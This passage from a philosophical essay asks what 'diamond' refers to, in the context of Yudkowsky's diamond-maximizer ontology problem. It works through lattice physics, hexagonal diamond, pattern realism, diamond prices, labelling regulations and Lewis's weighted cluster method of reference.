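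X-ray diffraction also gives direct evidence of the electrons between the nuclei. If each carbon atom in diamond had a perfectly round cloud of electrons, the spot labelled 222 in diamond's X-ray pattern would be missing. W. H. Bragg saw this spot faintly in 1921. Much of its strength comes from the charge concentrated between neighbouring atoms.

A more puzzling feature of the quantum account is that it seems to describe these electrons in two incompatible ways. Chemistry textbooks put a pair of them in each bond, while the band theory that explains why diamond is clear uses electron states spread across the whole crystal. The two descriptions can be the same state. Take two electrons with the same spin and two neighbouring bonds, and let $a$ and $b$ be states confined to one bond each. Because electrons are identical, their joint state has to change sign when they are swapped, so it is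 proportional to $a(1)b(2)-b(1)a(2)$. Now build two spread-out states, $s=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $t=(a-b)/\sqrt2$, which both cover both bonds. Multiplying out gives

$$s(1)t(2)-t(1)s(2) = -\,[a(1)b(2)-b(1)a(2)].$$

An overall minus sign has no physical effect, so the question of whether the electrons are "really" in the bonds or spread out has no answer. The same holds for every electron in diamond's full band, in the approximation that treats a crystal's electrons this way. It does not hold for a metal, whose partly filled band can't be divided into compact pairs, so the textbook picture of electrons in bonds still tells us something about diamond.

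The labels 1 and 2 don't identify particular electrons. There is no fact about which electron is in which bond, or which atom it came from. So "each atom shares one of its electrons with each neighbour" needs correcting to "there are two electrons' worth of charge in each bond". Nuclei of the same isotope are also identical, but in a crystal they stay near fixed places, and we can count how many have four neighbours without knowing which is which.

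To describe diamond as a carbon lattice, we have to choose how close two atoms must be to count as bonded, but for nearly all diamond the choice makes no difference. In a finished crystal, each atom has four neighbours at 1.54 ångströms and the next twelve are at 2.52, so any cut-off between 1.7 and 2.4 gives four bonds. Even where diamond meets graphite, Zhu calculates that the most stretched bond is 1.63 ångströms long and that the nearest graphite sheet settles 3.2 away. The choice does matter while a press is turning graphite into diamond. Layers that start 3.35 ångströms apart move to bonding distance and the charge between them builds up gradually, so two physicists with different thresholds would disagree about when the diamond came into existence.

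### Lattice

A lattice, in the strict sense, is an infinite set of points that repeats exactly. A real diamond is finite, and its nuclei don't sit exactly on those points. At room temperature they stray by about 0.04 ångströms in any direction. Cooling the diamond hardly reduces this because, according to quantum mechanics, the nuclei can't be at rest even at absolute zero. It is more accurate to say that their average positions repeat. X-ray diffraction confirms this, since vibration dims the spots in the diffraction pattern but leaves them sharp.

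Atoms can also be missing. Newsom and colleagues bombarded a very pure diamond plate with electrons and found about 600 vacant sites per billion near the surface. Each isolated vacancy leaves four atoms with only three neighbours, so about 2.4 atoms per million would newly fail the four-bond count. The researchers still called the plate a diamond, as anyone would, so "lattice" has to mean a nearly complete lattice.

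### Counting to four

Yudkowsky's definition omits the lattice and depends only on an atom's nearest neighbours, so it wrongly counts a fifth of the carbon in neopentane, a gas at room temperature, as diamond. Each neopentane molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, each of which carries three hydrogen atoms. Only the central atom meets the definition.

The count makes the opposite error with adamantane. Adamantane's ten carbon atoms form a cage with exactly the shape of a small piece of diamond, with hydrogen on the outside. Four of them have three carbon neighbours and six have two, so none passes. Yet adamantane is so close to diamond that heat and high pressure turn it into tiny cubic diamonds, as *Mechanism of Hexagonal Diamond Formation from small molecules with heavy atoms doping* reports. The smallest molecule in this family with a carbon atom that passes is triamantane,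 where one of the eighteen does.

The atoms on the surface of any diamond fail for the same reason as those in adamantane. How many do so depends on size. The repeating cube of the diamond structure has eight atoms and an edge of 0.357 nanometres. A block $N$ cubes wide therefore has $8N^3 = (2N)^3$ atoms. If the block is cut along the cube boundaries, exactly $(2N-1)^3$ of them have all four neighbours inside it, so the share that fails is

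$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2N}\right)^3.$$

With $N = 14$, the block is 5 nanometres wide, about the size of the nanodiamonds that manufacturers recover from explosions. Of its 21,952 atoms, 19,683 pass and 2,269 (10.3 percent) fail. A real particle would lose its loosest corner atoms, and other surface atoms would pair up, which would change the figure somewhat. In a block a millimetre wide, about one atom in two million fails.

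This may not matter much for Yudkowsky's purpose, because an agent with plenty of carbon would score better by making large crystals than by filling tanks with neopentane. But the count doesn't accurately describe what "diamond" refers to, and tightening it doesn't solve the problem. Requiring an atom's four neighbours to pass as well excludes neopentane, but it raises the failure rate in the nanodiamond to 19.9 percent. Checking atoms further out excludes more molecules, but also more of the surface.

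It is a mistake to apply the word "diamond" to single atoms. An atom on the surface is part of a diamond in the way that a brick at the end of a wall is part of the wall. On this view, "diamond" describes a piece of material, which leaves open how small a piece can be. Ten atoms seem too few and 22,000 are plenty, but no physical law sets a minimum between those numbers.

### Whether hexagonal diamond is diamond

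Every atom inside hexagonal diamond is bonded to four others. The same is true of the three hypothetical crystals in *Original Ultra-hard Orthorhombic Carbon allotropes C8 with lonsdaleite-type lon topology*, which arrange the same carbon tetrahedra differently. Whether any of these is diamond depends on how much structure beyond the nearest neighbours the word "diamond" is meant to include.

Cubic and hexagonal diamond differ along the bonds that join one layer to the next. Viewed along such a bond in cubic diamond, the three other bonds at the far end fall in the gaps between the three at the near end, whereas in hexagonal diamond they line up. Zhu also calculated crystals that mix the two kinds of layer, and found that each layer mostly keeps its character whatever surrounds it. Compared with cubic diamond, the energy per atom is 0.0068 eV higher when a third of the layers are hexagonal,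 0.0105 eV higher when half are, and 0.0277 eV higher when all are. So there are intermediate crystals, with no obvious boundary between cubic and hexagonal diamond.

Ordinary diamonds often contain some hexagonal stacking as a flaw. This fed a long dispute over lonsdaleite, the hexagonal form reported in a meteorite in 1967. According to Scientific American, some researchers argued that it was only cubic diamond with defects. The mineralogist Oliver Tschauner, who reviewed the Zhengzhou paper, explains that very defective cubic diamond gives nearly the same X-ray pattern as lonsdaleite. The pattern of true lonsdaleite has a few extra peaks, and the Zhengzhou sample showed them. Defects also distinguish the two crystals. In cubic diamond, a nitrogen atom next to a vacancy forms the same defect whichever neighbouring site is vacant. *Nitrogen-vacancy centre in lonsdaleite* (2025) describes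 several distinct forms of this defect in the hexagonal crystal, including one that cubic diamond can't have.

So scientists can establish which structure a sample has, but that doesn't settle whether to call it diamond. Their usage is mixed. NSFC describes hexagonal diamond as an allotrope of conventional diamond, meaning another form of the same element, which is also true of graphite. But researchers also say "cubic diamond", and the adjective would be redundant if all diamond were cubic. Mineralogists had already classed diamond as cubic in the nineteenth century, from the shapes of its crystals, and X-rays revealed the arrangement of its atoms in 1913. But for decades after that, nobody knew of another form of four-bonded carbon that the word might cover. The most natural reading of that history is that "diamond" referred to cubic diamond and nobody had decided whether it also covered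 anything like the hexagonal form, so extending the word now would be a new decision.

### Below the nucleus

Protons and neutrons consist of quarks, and in quantum field theory quarks and electrons are excitations of fields that fill all of space. A carbon-12 nucleus contains 18 up quarks and 18 down quarks, not counting short-lived quark-antiquark pairs. Three helium-4 nuclei contain the same number of each, so counting quarks doesn't distinguish diamond from helium gas.

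In nuclear and quantum physics, carbon can still be identified by a single bound nucleus with six units of electric charge. We can measure that charge from outside without knowing what the nucleus consists of, and if quarks had parts, the charges of those parts would still have to add up to six. This largely answers the worry raised on Arbital about an unknown substrate, at least for the question of what "carbon" refers to.

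Arbital suggests searching an unfamiliar world model for things made of six each of three smaller things, with each one joined to four others like it in a tetrahedron. The idea is good, but a template that requires exactly six neutrons is too strict. It excludes carbon-13, so about 5 percent of the sites in an ordinary diamond fail because the atom or one of its neighbours has a seventh neutron.

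In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a general reason to trust such searches. He held that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. A one-carat diamond has about $10^{22}$ nuclei, so listing their positions takes three times that many numbers. The edge length of one repeating cube, together with the stone's orientation, shape and flaws, gives nearly every position to within about a tenth of an ångström. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, adds that we should accept a pattern as a real object when theories that include it explain and predict well. The carbon lattice easily meets this test, since theories that include it predict how diamond cleaves and which light it absorbs. On this view, the lattice is real whether it is made of tiny partless atoms, quantum fields or something else.

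The imaginary AIXI-atomic concludes that our universe is a simulation. David Chalmers argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and *Reality+* (2022) that if physicists discovered this, they would have learned what tables are made of, and tables would still exist. By the same argument, diamonds would still be carbon lattices, with computation as their lowest level.

The most serious objection is that patterns are too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Any collection of the right size will satisfy the claim that some relation among its members has a certain structure. For example, we could pair each of 21,952 grains of sand with an atom in the nanodiamond, and call two grains "neighbours" when their atoms are neighbours. The sand would then have the structure of diamond. Dennett can reply that the list of pairings is as long as the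 list it was supposed to replace. A better reply is that the relations have to be causal. Pushing one carbon atom moves its neighbours, but pushing a grain of sand does not move a "neighbour" across the beach.

Computer simulations make the objection harder to answer, because a good one reproduces the causal relations. Li and colleagues modelled a block of 64 atoms, and a fuller simulation could calculate how each atom responds to a push. Nobody would say that such a program had made diamond, so a causal pattern isn't enough. Calling something a carbon lattice also means that it belongs to the same world as our stones, files and hands, so that it could in principle scratch our glass. Chalmers draws a similar distinction. If we have always lived in a simulation, he argues, our word "diamond" has always referred to the computed stones around us, but a simulation on a laptop inside our world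 still contains no diamond.

This seems right, but it makes the pattern view more modest. The pattern defines what kind of thing diamond is, but we also need our dealings with actual stones to determine which level of reality to look for it in.

Roughly, "a lattice of carbon" survives as the claim that diamond is a solid in our surroundings in which nearly all the nuclei have six units of charge and stay near the sites of the diamond cubic structure, with electrons concentrated between each interior nucleus and its four nearest neighbours. This claim can be stated in the new physics, and it is true of diamonds but false of glass, sapphire, graphite and neopentane. Physics doesn't settle how much nitrogen a diamond can contain, how small it can be or whether the hexagonal form counts, but an ordinary cut diamond fits the description whatever we decide. It would fail to fit only if "carbon"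 had to mean atoms without parts, a requirement chemists dropped when they learned about nuclei.

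## Do "valuable" and "sold as diamond" help to settle what diamond is?

"Hard", "clear" and "carbon lattice" describe the stone. "Valuable" and "sold as diamond" describe how people treat it: buyers pay a lot for it and sellers call it diamond. A castaway's diamond is still hard, but nobody will give him anything for it until a ship arrives.

"Valuable" and "sold as diamond" describe how people treat diamond, so new physics hardly affects them. The discovery of the nucleus, for example, didn't make jewellers change their prices. But to use "valuable" in the new model, we first have to find people, money and shops in it. That is harder than finding a crystal, because a customer is a far more complicated arrangement of nuclei and electrons than a diamond is. It isn't circular, though, because we can do it without knowing what diamond is. "Sold as diamond" isn't circular either, even though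 it contains the word "diamond". We only have to find the spoken or printed word, which we can recognise without knowing what it refers to. If nobody could identify people in the new model, both descriptions would be useless, even if the model described every diamond correctly.

### What a carat costs

A diamond's price can change without any change in the stone. Randall's *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (2026) reports that the average price of a standard one-carat (0.2-gram) natural diamond on Rapaport, a diamond trading platform, fell from $8,007 in September 2021 to about $3,898 in September 2026. A stone kept in a drawer for those five years lost about half its price but was physically the same. Part of the cause was increased production of laboratory-grown diamonds. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges*,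 factories, mostly in China and India, raised the world's output of jewellery-quality laboratory-grown diamonds from about 6 million carats in 2020 to more than 60 million in 2025. In July 2026 the mining company De Beers announced that it would halt its Venetia mine in South Africa for more than two years to limit supply. If this works, it will raise the price of diamonds already in New York without changing the stones.

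Laboratory-grown stones have become much cheaper still. The average price of a one-carat stone had fallen from $3,410 to $892 by January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The Jerusalem Post gives a retail average of $792 for 2026, compared with $4,661 for an equivalent natural diamond. The trade magazine JCK reports that a high-quality three-carat round stone cost $126 a carat wholesale in early 2026, or $378 in total.

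Most manufactured diamond, by weight, is not valuable. It is grit for saws and drills, which sells for well under a dollar a carat. Cut diamonds are still valuable by most standards, since even $126 a carat comes to $630 a gram, well above the price of gold. In September 2026 an auction house estimated an 8.03-carat blue diamond at $2 million to $2.6 million, which is at least $249,000 a carat. People believe that diamond is valuable because they mostly see the stones in jewellers' windows, which is also why they believe that diamonds are clear. Rubies are valuable too, so the description doesn't distinguish diamonds from them.

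Like "hard", "valuable" can describe a disposition, since we could call a buried diamond valuable because it would fetch a high price if someone dug it up. But while all diamonds can be hard at the same time, their owners couldn't sell them all at today's prices, which depend on few being on offer. The collapse in laboratory-grown prices is a mild version of what would happen if they tried.

### Two matching stones with different prices

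Randall compares two stones that are both specified as nearly colourless, with very slight flaws and an excellent cut. The laboratory-grown one costs around $450 and the natural one between $2,800 and $3,200. Both fit the corrected description of a carbon lattice equally well. If price helped to determine what diamond is, the natural stone would better qualify as diamond, although nothing in the arrangement of nuclei and electrons would explain why. More plausibly, the price depends on something other than the lattice.

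Whether "valuable" and "sold as diamond" help to settle what diamond is depends mostly on where the stone came from. Most natural diamonds crystallised deep in the Earth over a billion years ago, while a laboratory-grown stone takes a few weeks in a press or a chamber of hot gas. A gem laboratory can usually tell them apart by how their nitrogen atoms are grouped and how the crystal grew.

A stone's origin is a fact about its past, and physicists can describe it in the new physics without mentioning buyers. "Natural" is therefore a physical description, even if people care about it only because of buyers. Someone who thinks only mined stones are diamonds is proposing another candidate for what "diamond" refers to, and physicists could find that candidate in the new model too.

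However, price is an unreliable guide to origin. Journalists for CBC News' *Are you overpaying for a lab-grown diamond?* paid vastly different prices for two laboratory-grown stones of the same weight, colour, cut, clarity and shape. One came from the retailer Blue Nile for 1,639 Canadian dollars and the other from a vendor on Alibaba. Price is not a reliable guide to quality either. The Jerusalem Post describes a similar experiment by Wirecutter, whose reporter sent purchases to the Gemological Institute of America (GIA), a leading grading laboratory. GIA found a $144 stone from AliExpress nearly flawless and rejected a $150 stone from TikTok for poor polishing.

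### What a seller may call a diamond

"Sold as diamond" seems easier to define, because regulators and standards bodies have written rules for the word. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deleted "natural" from its definition of diamond in *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018), reasoning that laboratory products with "essentially the same optical, physical, and chemical properties as mined diamonds are also diamonds".

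The definition that remains requires a mineral of essentially pure carbon, crystallised in the cubic system, with a hardness of 10 on the Mohs scale, and also gives a density and a refractive index. Two of the five folk descriptions, "hard" and "carbon lattice", are in the American definition. "Valuable" is not, and neither is "clear", since the definition allows for many colours. Hexagonal diamond doesn't qualify because it isn't cubic. The word "mineral" is a little odd here, because mineralogists usually reserve it for things that form naturally, but the FTC explained clearly what it meant.

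American sellers still can't describe a laboratory-grown stone only as "diamond". They must state clearly that people made it, as the trade magazine National Jeweler emphasises. The *Guides* interpret a law against deceptive trade practices, so the FTC asks how a reasonable buyer would understand a claim. A buyer who reads only "diamond" may assume that the stone came out of the ground, so in the FTC's view the word can be deceptive even when it is true of the stone.

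Most other rules reserve the unqualified word "diamond" for natural stones. The international standard, ISO's *Jewellery. Consumer confidence in the diamond industry* (2015), defines a diamond as "created by nature", according to CIBJO (2015), the World Jewellery Confederation. A French decree has imposed the same restriction since January 2002. A dealer in synthetic diamonds asked for new terminology, but the economy ministry refused to amend the decree in October 2023, as Hossenlopp reports in *Ministry of the Economy and Finance issues its decision*. Some people in the trade thought that "synthétique" made their stones sound inferior and put French sellers at a disadvantage, but most responses to an official consultation favoured keeping the decree, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

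India adopted a modified version of the ISO standard in January 2026, according to Indian Jeweller's *BIS Notifies New Diamond Terminology Standard* (2026). DeshGujarat's *BIS issues new norms for lab-grown diamonds, mandates clear labelling* (2026) lists "fake", "artificial" and abbreviations among the forbidden names. News reports call the standard a mandate, but Indian standards are usually voluntary unless a separate order makes them compulsory.

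| Rules | Does the definition of "diamond" include laboratory-grown stones? | What a seller may call one |
|---|---|---|
| United States (FTC) | Yes | "Diamond" with a clear disclosure, such as "laboratory-grown", "laboratory-created" or the maker's name followed by "-created"; "cultured diamond" if the seller also makes clear that it is not mined |
| International (ISO) | No | "Synthetic diamond", "laboratory-grown diamond" or "laboratory-created diamond", but not "lab grown" or "lab diamond" |
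| France | No | One of two permitted names, such as "diamant synthétique", but not "diamant de culture" |
| India | No | "Laboratory-grown diamond" or "laboratory-created diamond", but not "lab diamond" or "LGD" |

The disagreement is partly about how the adjective affects the meaning of "diamond". The FTC treats a laboratory-grown diamond as a kind of diamond, like a brown diamond. Under the ISO definition, "laboratory-grown" is more like "decoy" in "decoy duck", since a decoy duck isn't a duck. The permitted adjectives differ too, so a stone sold as "laboratory-grown diamond" in Mumbai needs another name in Paris. CIBJO has decided that its guides should allow only "synthetic", according to a September 2026 update to National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018).

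Disagreements about what may be sold as diamond are not disagreements about the crystal. A trade guideline from the Kimberley Process (2018), the international scheme against conflict diamonds, reserves "diamond" for natural stones. It defines a synthetic diamond as an artificial product with essentially the same physical characteristics as a diamond. Applying that definition requires knowing what those characteristics are, so even the rule that excludes laboratory-grown stones relies on a physical description of diamond.

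GIA doesn't decide what sellers may call a stone, but it has also changed its vocabulary. It announced in *Change reflects narrow color and clarity range of the manufactured product* (2025) that it would stop describing laboratory-grown stones in the colour and clarity terms it developed for natural diamonds. Since October 2025 it has rated them "Premium" or "Standard", or given no assessment. Its president, Pritesh Patel, said that most of them fall into a narrow range and that the old terms were not meant for "a manufactured product", JewelleryNet reports. The new ratings still rely on the old grades, since a Premium stone needs colour grade D and a clarity of at least VVS, according to GemGuide's *Trade in Focus* (2025). GIA also still uses the word "diamond" for laboratory-grown stones, and *Laboratory-Grown Diamond Assessment Criteria* (2025) even calls such a stone "a diamond" without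 any qualifier.

### Zirconia, moissanite and fraud

A simulant is something that looks like diamond but has a different composition and structure. The most common is cubic zirconia, a crystal of zirconium and oxygen. It is clear and fairly hard, at 8 to 8.5 on the Mohs scale, but it weighs about two thirds more than a diamond of the same size. Moissanite, or silicon carbide, is a closer match. Its hardness is about 9.25, and half of its atoms are carbon. Each carbon atom has four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron, as in diamond, but the neighbours are silicon atoms, so moissanite scores zero on Yudkowsky's count.

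Jewellers sell diamond and cubic zirconia honestly under their own names. But suppose one of them sells a cubic zirconia as a one-carat diamond for $3,898, and the buyer never has it tested. As long as nobody finds out, the stone could fetch a similar price again. "Valuable" and "sold as diamond" are then both true of it, even though it is not a carbon lattice.

If a jeweller sold a ring with a fake diamond and a test exposed the fraud, people would say that the ring never contained a diamond, not that it contained one until the test. If "diamond" simply meant "thing sold as diamond", the jeweller's claim would have become true when he made the sale, and he couldn't have lied about what the stone was. People do lie about this, and courts punish them for it, so selling a stone as diamond can't be what makes it diamond.

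Something can even be "sold as diamond" when there is no stone. According to Randall, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleges that the co-founder of a jewellery company sold investors stakes in diamonds he never owned. Someone who used such sales to look for diamond in the new model would find contracts and bank transfers.

In a different fraud, which involves real carbon, a dealer sells a laboratory-grown stone as natural at the natural price. All five folk descriptions are true of the stone, including "valuable", but the buyer has still been cheated. The dealer lied about its origin, which isn't on the list. This shows that buyers care about origin, but not that the stone isn't diamond, just as farmed salmon sold as wild is still salmon.

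### Asking the jeweller

Most people can't tell a diamond from moissanite, but they can still talk about diamonds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained how in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), using gold as his main example. Many people wear, buy or sell gold, but only some of them need to know how to test it, because the others can rely on those who do. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He compared words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he was still talking about elms when he said "elm".

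On this account, "the thing sold as diamond" works as a pointer. A customer who knows nothing about carbon can ask whether a stone is a diamond and mean whatever the experts would test for. Someone with only the new physics could likewise start with the word on the label and go from the customer to the jeweller to the gem laboratory. A technician there might shine a laser on the stone and measure how the scattered light has changed. Diamond's strongest signal is a shift of about 1,332 waves per centimetre, which comes from the two halves of the carbon lattice vibrating against each other. The route therefore ends at an arrangement of nuclei and electrons, and it would also identify a piece of glass on the jeweller's tray.

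The pointer can't simply lead to the result of a test, however, because tests can be fooled. Jewellers used to rely on a probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat. Cubic zirconia conducts heat badly, so the probe easily caught it. But when moissanite came on the market in the late 1990s, many probes identified it as diamond. Jewellers didn't conclude that moissanite was diamond. They bought better testers. So customers defer to what the experts are trying to detect, which a particular instrument may get wrong. (Whether ordinary speakers consistently defer in this way is partly a question for experiments, which come later.)

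Deference works less well for laboratory-grown stones. A French official and an American one would both accept a gemmologist's finding that a stone grew in a chamber of gas last year, but they would still disagree about whether it meets the definition of "diamond". More testing won't help because they already agree about the stone. Some of those who want to settle the matter also have money at stake. Jeweller's *India moves to protect natural diamonds; government mandate issued* attributes the new standard to lobbying by the Indian jewellery industry, while in Sharma (2025) the head of a jewellery company argues that there is no real difference between natural and laboratory-grown diamonds. Putnam's experts can tell one material from another, but that skill doesn't give them authority over which of two materials an ordinary word should cover.

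### When a regulator uses the word

There is still a good case for treating "sold as diamond" as part of the concept when jewellers and regulators use it. "Diamant" on a French price tag is a legal term, and the decree determines whether it is used correctly. Similarly, a winemaker in another region can't legally put "champagne" on a French label, however similar the wine. Someone who translated the decree into the new physics and kept only the crystal structure would get the law wrong.

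A regulator's use of the word can also include requirements that tell us nothing about the material. The FTC expects a jeweller to use "diamond" without qualification only for a stone with at least 17 polished facets, but cutting those facets doesn't change what the stone is made of. The FTC can also change its requirements. Its definition excluded laboratory-grown stones until 16 August 2018.

But although "changes in the market" prompted the FTC to act, the reason it gave was those stones' optical, physical and chemical properties. It was deferring to a physical test, as a customer does, and didn't claim to be turning the stones into diamonds.

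So it seems best to allow two uses of the word. In ordinary use, "sold as diamond" helps us find the material but doesn't determine what counts as diamond, because a seller can be wrong or dishonest. In the trade use of most countries, the word refers only to pieces of that material that were mined. How much weight the social descriptions should get when they conflict with the physical ones depends on how descriptions combine, but the conflict is narrower than the price gap suggests. If a tray holds a mined diamond, a laboratory-grown one and a cubic zirconia, both uses include the mined diamond and exclude the zirconia, and they differ only over the laboratory-grown stone.

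## How do partly true descriptions add up to one referent?

"Clear" is true of a pure diamond crystal but false of much of what miners dig up. "Valuable" is false of most manufactured diamond, and even "carbon lattice" had to be reworded to be true. If "diamond" can refer only to a kind that fits all five folk descriptions without exception, it probably refers to nothing. The philosopher David Lewis worked out the best-known alternative, a method for finding what a set of descriptions refers to when some of them are slightly wrong.

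### The detective's story

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a detective's account of a country-house murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y and Z met last week in a bar in Reading, and at 11:17 on Tuesday night Y went up to the attic and set a time bomb. The detective never says who X, Y and Z are, but his audience can follow him because they already understand every other word he uses. Lewis calls this background vocabulary "O-terms". They can be words of any sort, as long as people understood them before the story began.

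We can find out who the three names refer to by replacing each with a variable, which turns the story into a set of conditions that three people might meet. Any three people who meet all the conditions are a realization of the story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only realization, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

The method works in the same way for "diamond". Let $D(x)$ stand for "$x$ is hard, is clear, is a lattice of carbon, is valuable, and is sold under the word 'diamond'". The statement that something or other meets these conditions, $\exists x\,D(x)$, is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The definition is

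$$\text{diamond} = \iota x\,D(x),$$

where $\iota x$ means "the one and only $x$ such that". If nothing satisfies $D$, or if several things do, then on the strict version of the method the word has no referent.

The quotation marks around "diamond" inside $D$ must stay. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis (1970) requires that a theory use its new names only to stand for their referents, and the word on a jeweller's label doesn't meet that requirement. If we replaced that word with a variable too, the last condition would become "$x$ is sold as $x$", which is true of anything sold honestly.

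With this definition, we can map a concept by deduction. If diamond is whatever uniquely satisfies $D$, and the new physics implies that a certain arrangement of nuclei and electrons uniquely satisfies $D$, then diamond is that arrangement. Lewis argues that scientific identifications, such as that of water with H₂O, often follow in this way from what scientists already accept. Many philosophers had thought that scientists added these identifications as extra laws to make their theories simpler.

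"Uniquely" matters here, as Lewis's example of hormones shows. Biologists might introduce a hormone as the substance, of unknown composition, that a certain gland secretes and that controls certain reactions. To identify it with a chemical formula, biochemists need to know that the gland secretes nothing else that does the same job. In the case of diamond, physicists have to rule out rivals as well as show that a carbon lattice fits. (They also need the background vocabulary to keep its meaning, which is a matter for later.)

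### 11:17 or 11:37

Suppose the detective got one detail wrong, and Y went to the attic at 11:37. Nobody did everything in the story as he told it, so the story has no realization. But the names X, Y and Z clearly still refer to people. Lewis says that they refer to the people of whom the corrected story is true, who are a near-realization of the original.

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* calls something a near-realization of a theory if it realizes a slightly weakened or slightly corrected version of that theory. Deleting the time from the detective's story weakens it, and changing 11:17 to 11:37 corrects it. "Diamond is clear" can be weakened to "some diamonds are clear" or corrected to "pure, uncracked diamond crystals are clear".

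A theory's names refer to its nearest realization, meaning the things that come closest to fitting its descriptions, provided that only one realization is nearest and that it is near enough. Lewis admits that nearness is hard to analyse but thinks it is easy to understand. His example of a theory that comes nowhere near being realized is the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. A borderline case is "dephlogisticated air", the phlogiston theorists' name for a gas. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis supposes it to be indeterminate whether this name refers to oxygen or to nothing.

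Lewis at first held that if two candidates fitted a name's descriptions equally well, the name referred to neither, just as "the moon of Mars" fails to refer because Mars has two moons. In *Reduction of Mind* he leans towards calling such a name ambiguous. The later view suits the jewellery trade better, because French and American regulators define "diamond" differently but both use the word to refer to something.

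### Satisfying most of the list

A slight correction can fix a description that gets a time wrong, but other descriptions may be plain false. Lewis handles these with a cluster. He wanted to define words such as "pain" by everyday platitudes about the mind, and to allow for a few errors he proposed "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them". This means that a candidate fits if most of the platitudes are true of it. The general idea wasn't new. MIT's lecture notes *Naming & Necessity, Lecture One* credit Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Searle with the theory that an ordinary name refers to whatever fits "most or enough" of the descriptions people associate with it.

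With five descriptions, "most" means at least three. There are ten ways to choose three descriptions, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five. Anything that fits a selection of four or five also fits a selection of three, so only the ten selections of three matter. With the letters H (hard), C (clear), L (carbon lattice), V (valuable) and S (sold as diamond), they are

$$\text{HCL, HCV, HCS, HLV, HLS, HVS, CLV, CLS, CVS, LVS}.$$

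Someone buying diamond might get a bag of black industrial diamond grit, or a piece of moissanite (silicon carbide, the closest lookalike) that a dishonest jeweller sells as a diamond for the full price. Moissanite is hard in the everyday sense.

| | Hard | Clear | Carbon lattice | Valuable | Sold as diamond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black diamond grit | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
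| Moissanite sold as diamond | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Both the grit and the fake qualify as diamond, but the grit fits only one of the ten selections (HLS) while the fake fits four, so the fake is nearer to being diamond. A black diamond still in the ground doesn't qualify, because it has only two of the five properties. It is hard and it is a carbon lattice, but nobody has sold it and nobody would pay much for it. It would qualify once somebody crushed it and put it on sale as diamond grit.

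In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) objects that Lewis's cluster counts every description equally and that it isn't clear how to count descriptions. These objections help explain what has gone wrong. The jeweller's single lie, that the stone was a diamond, gave the fake two points, for "valuable" and "sold as diamond". The grit got only one point for "carbon lattice", although that description contains several separate facts.

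Suppose we split "carbon lattice" into $k$ descriptions, such as "contains no silicon" and "every interior atom has four carbon neighbours", each true of the grit and false of the moissanite. The grit then satisfies $2+k$ of the $4+k$ descriptions, while the moissanite still satisfies four. They are level at $k=2$, and the grit is ahead at $k=3$. At $k=4$ there are eight descriptions, so "most" means at least five, and the moissanite no longer qualifies, even though only the list has changed.

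### Giving the lattice more weight

The obvious repair is to let some descriptions count for more than others. Saul Kripke allowed for this when he stated the cluster theory, which he went on to attack. According to a University of Washington handout, *Kripke's Objections to the Cluster Theory*, a name refers to the one object that satisfies "most, or a weighted most" of the associated properties. Papineau suggests ranking the assumptions by how much they contribute to the definition and accepting a candidate with a reasonably high "score".

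Neither Lewis nor Papineau gives a formula, so the one used here is only an illustration. Each description $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. Each candidate $x$ gets a degree of fit $f_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, and its score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,f_i(x).$$

Let the carbon lattice have weight $w$, and let the other four descriptions share the rest equally, so that each has weight $(1-w)/4$. The grit earns $w$ for its lattice plus two of the smaller weights, and the fake earns all four smaller weights:

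$$\text{grit} = w + \frac{2(1-w)}{4} = \frac{1+w}{2}, \qquad \text{fake} = \frac{4(1-w)}{4} = 1-w.$$

The grit scores higher only if $w$ is greater than 1/3. At $w = 1/3$, each of the other descriptions has a weight of 1/6, so the lattice has to count for more than twice as much as any of them. The split list gave the same threshold. The two candidates tied at $k=2$, when the lattice took up two of the six places, or a third of the list. Splitting a description therefore implicitly gives it extra weight.

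The weight $w$ must be even larger for the buried black diamond. It scores $w + (1-w)/4$, which exceeds the fake's score only if $w$ is greater than 3/7, that is, more than three times the weight of each other description.

| Weight of the lattice | Weight of each other description | Black grit | Buried black diamond | Moissanite sold as diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
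| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

With a lattice weight of 0.5 and a pass mark of 0.6, all three cases come out as most people would want. But the degrees of fit matter as much as the weights. If we give moissanite half marks for "carbon lattice", because half of its atoms are carbon, its score rises to $1-w/2$, and the grit wins only if $w$ is greater than 1/2. If we instead give moissanite no marks for the lattice and define "hard" as able to withstand 70 GPa, as diamond can, moissanite gets no marks for hardness either, and the grit wins whenever $w$ is greater than 1/5. So someone could get the result they wanted by adjusting the fits without changing the weights.

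### Kinds and stones

All the candidates so far have been particular things, such as a bag of grit or a stone in a ring. But Lewis's definition requires a single referent, and millions of stones are diamonds. "Diamond" names a kind of material, which his method allows because he says names can stand for substances and species as well as individuals. The descriptions determine which kind the word names, but a stone doesn't have to fit all of them to belong to that kind. A cat without a tail is still a cat, even if "has a tail" is among the descriptions that tell us which animals "cat" refers to. In the same way, the black diamond in the ground can belong to the kind while fitting only two of the descriptions.

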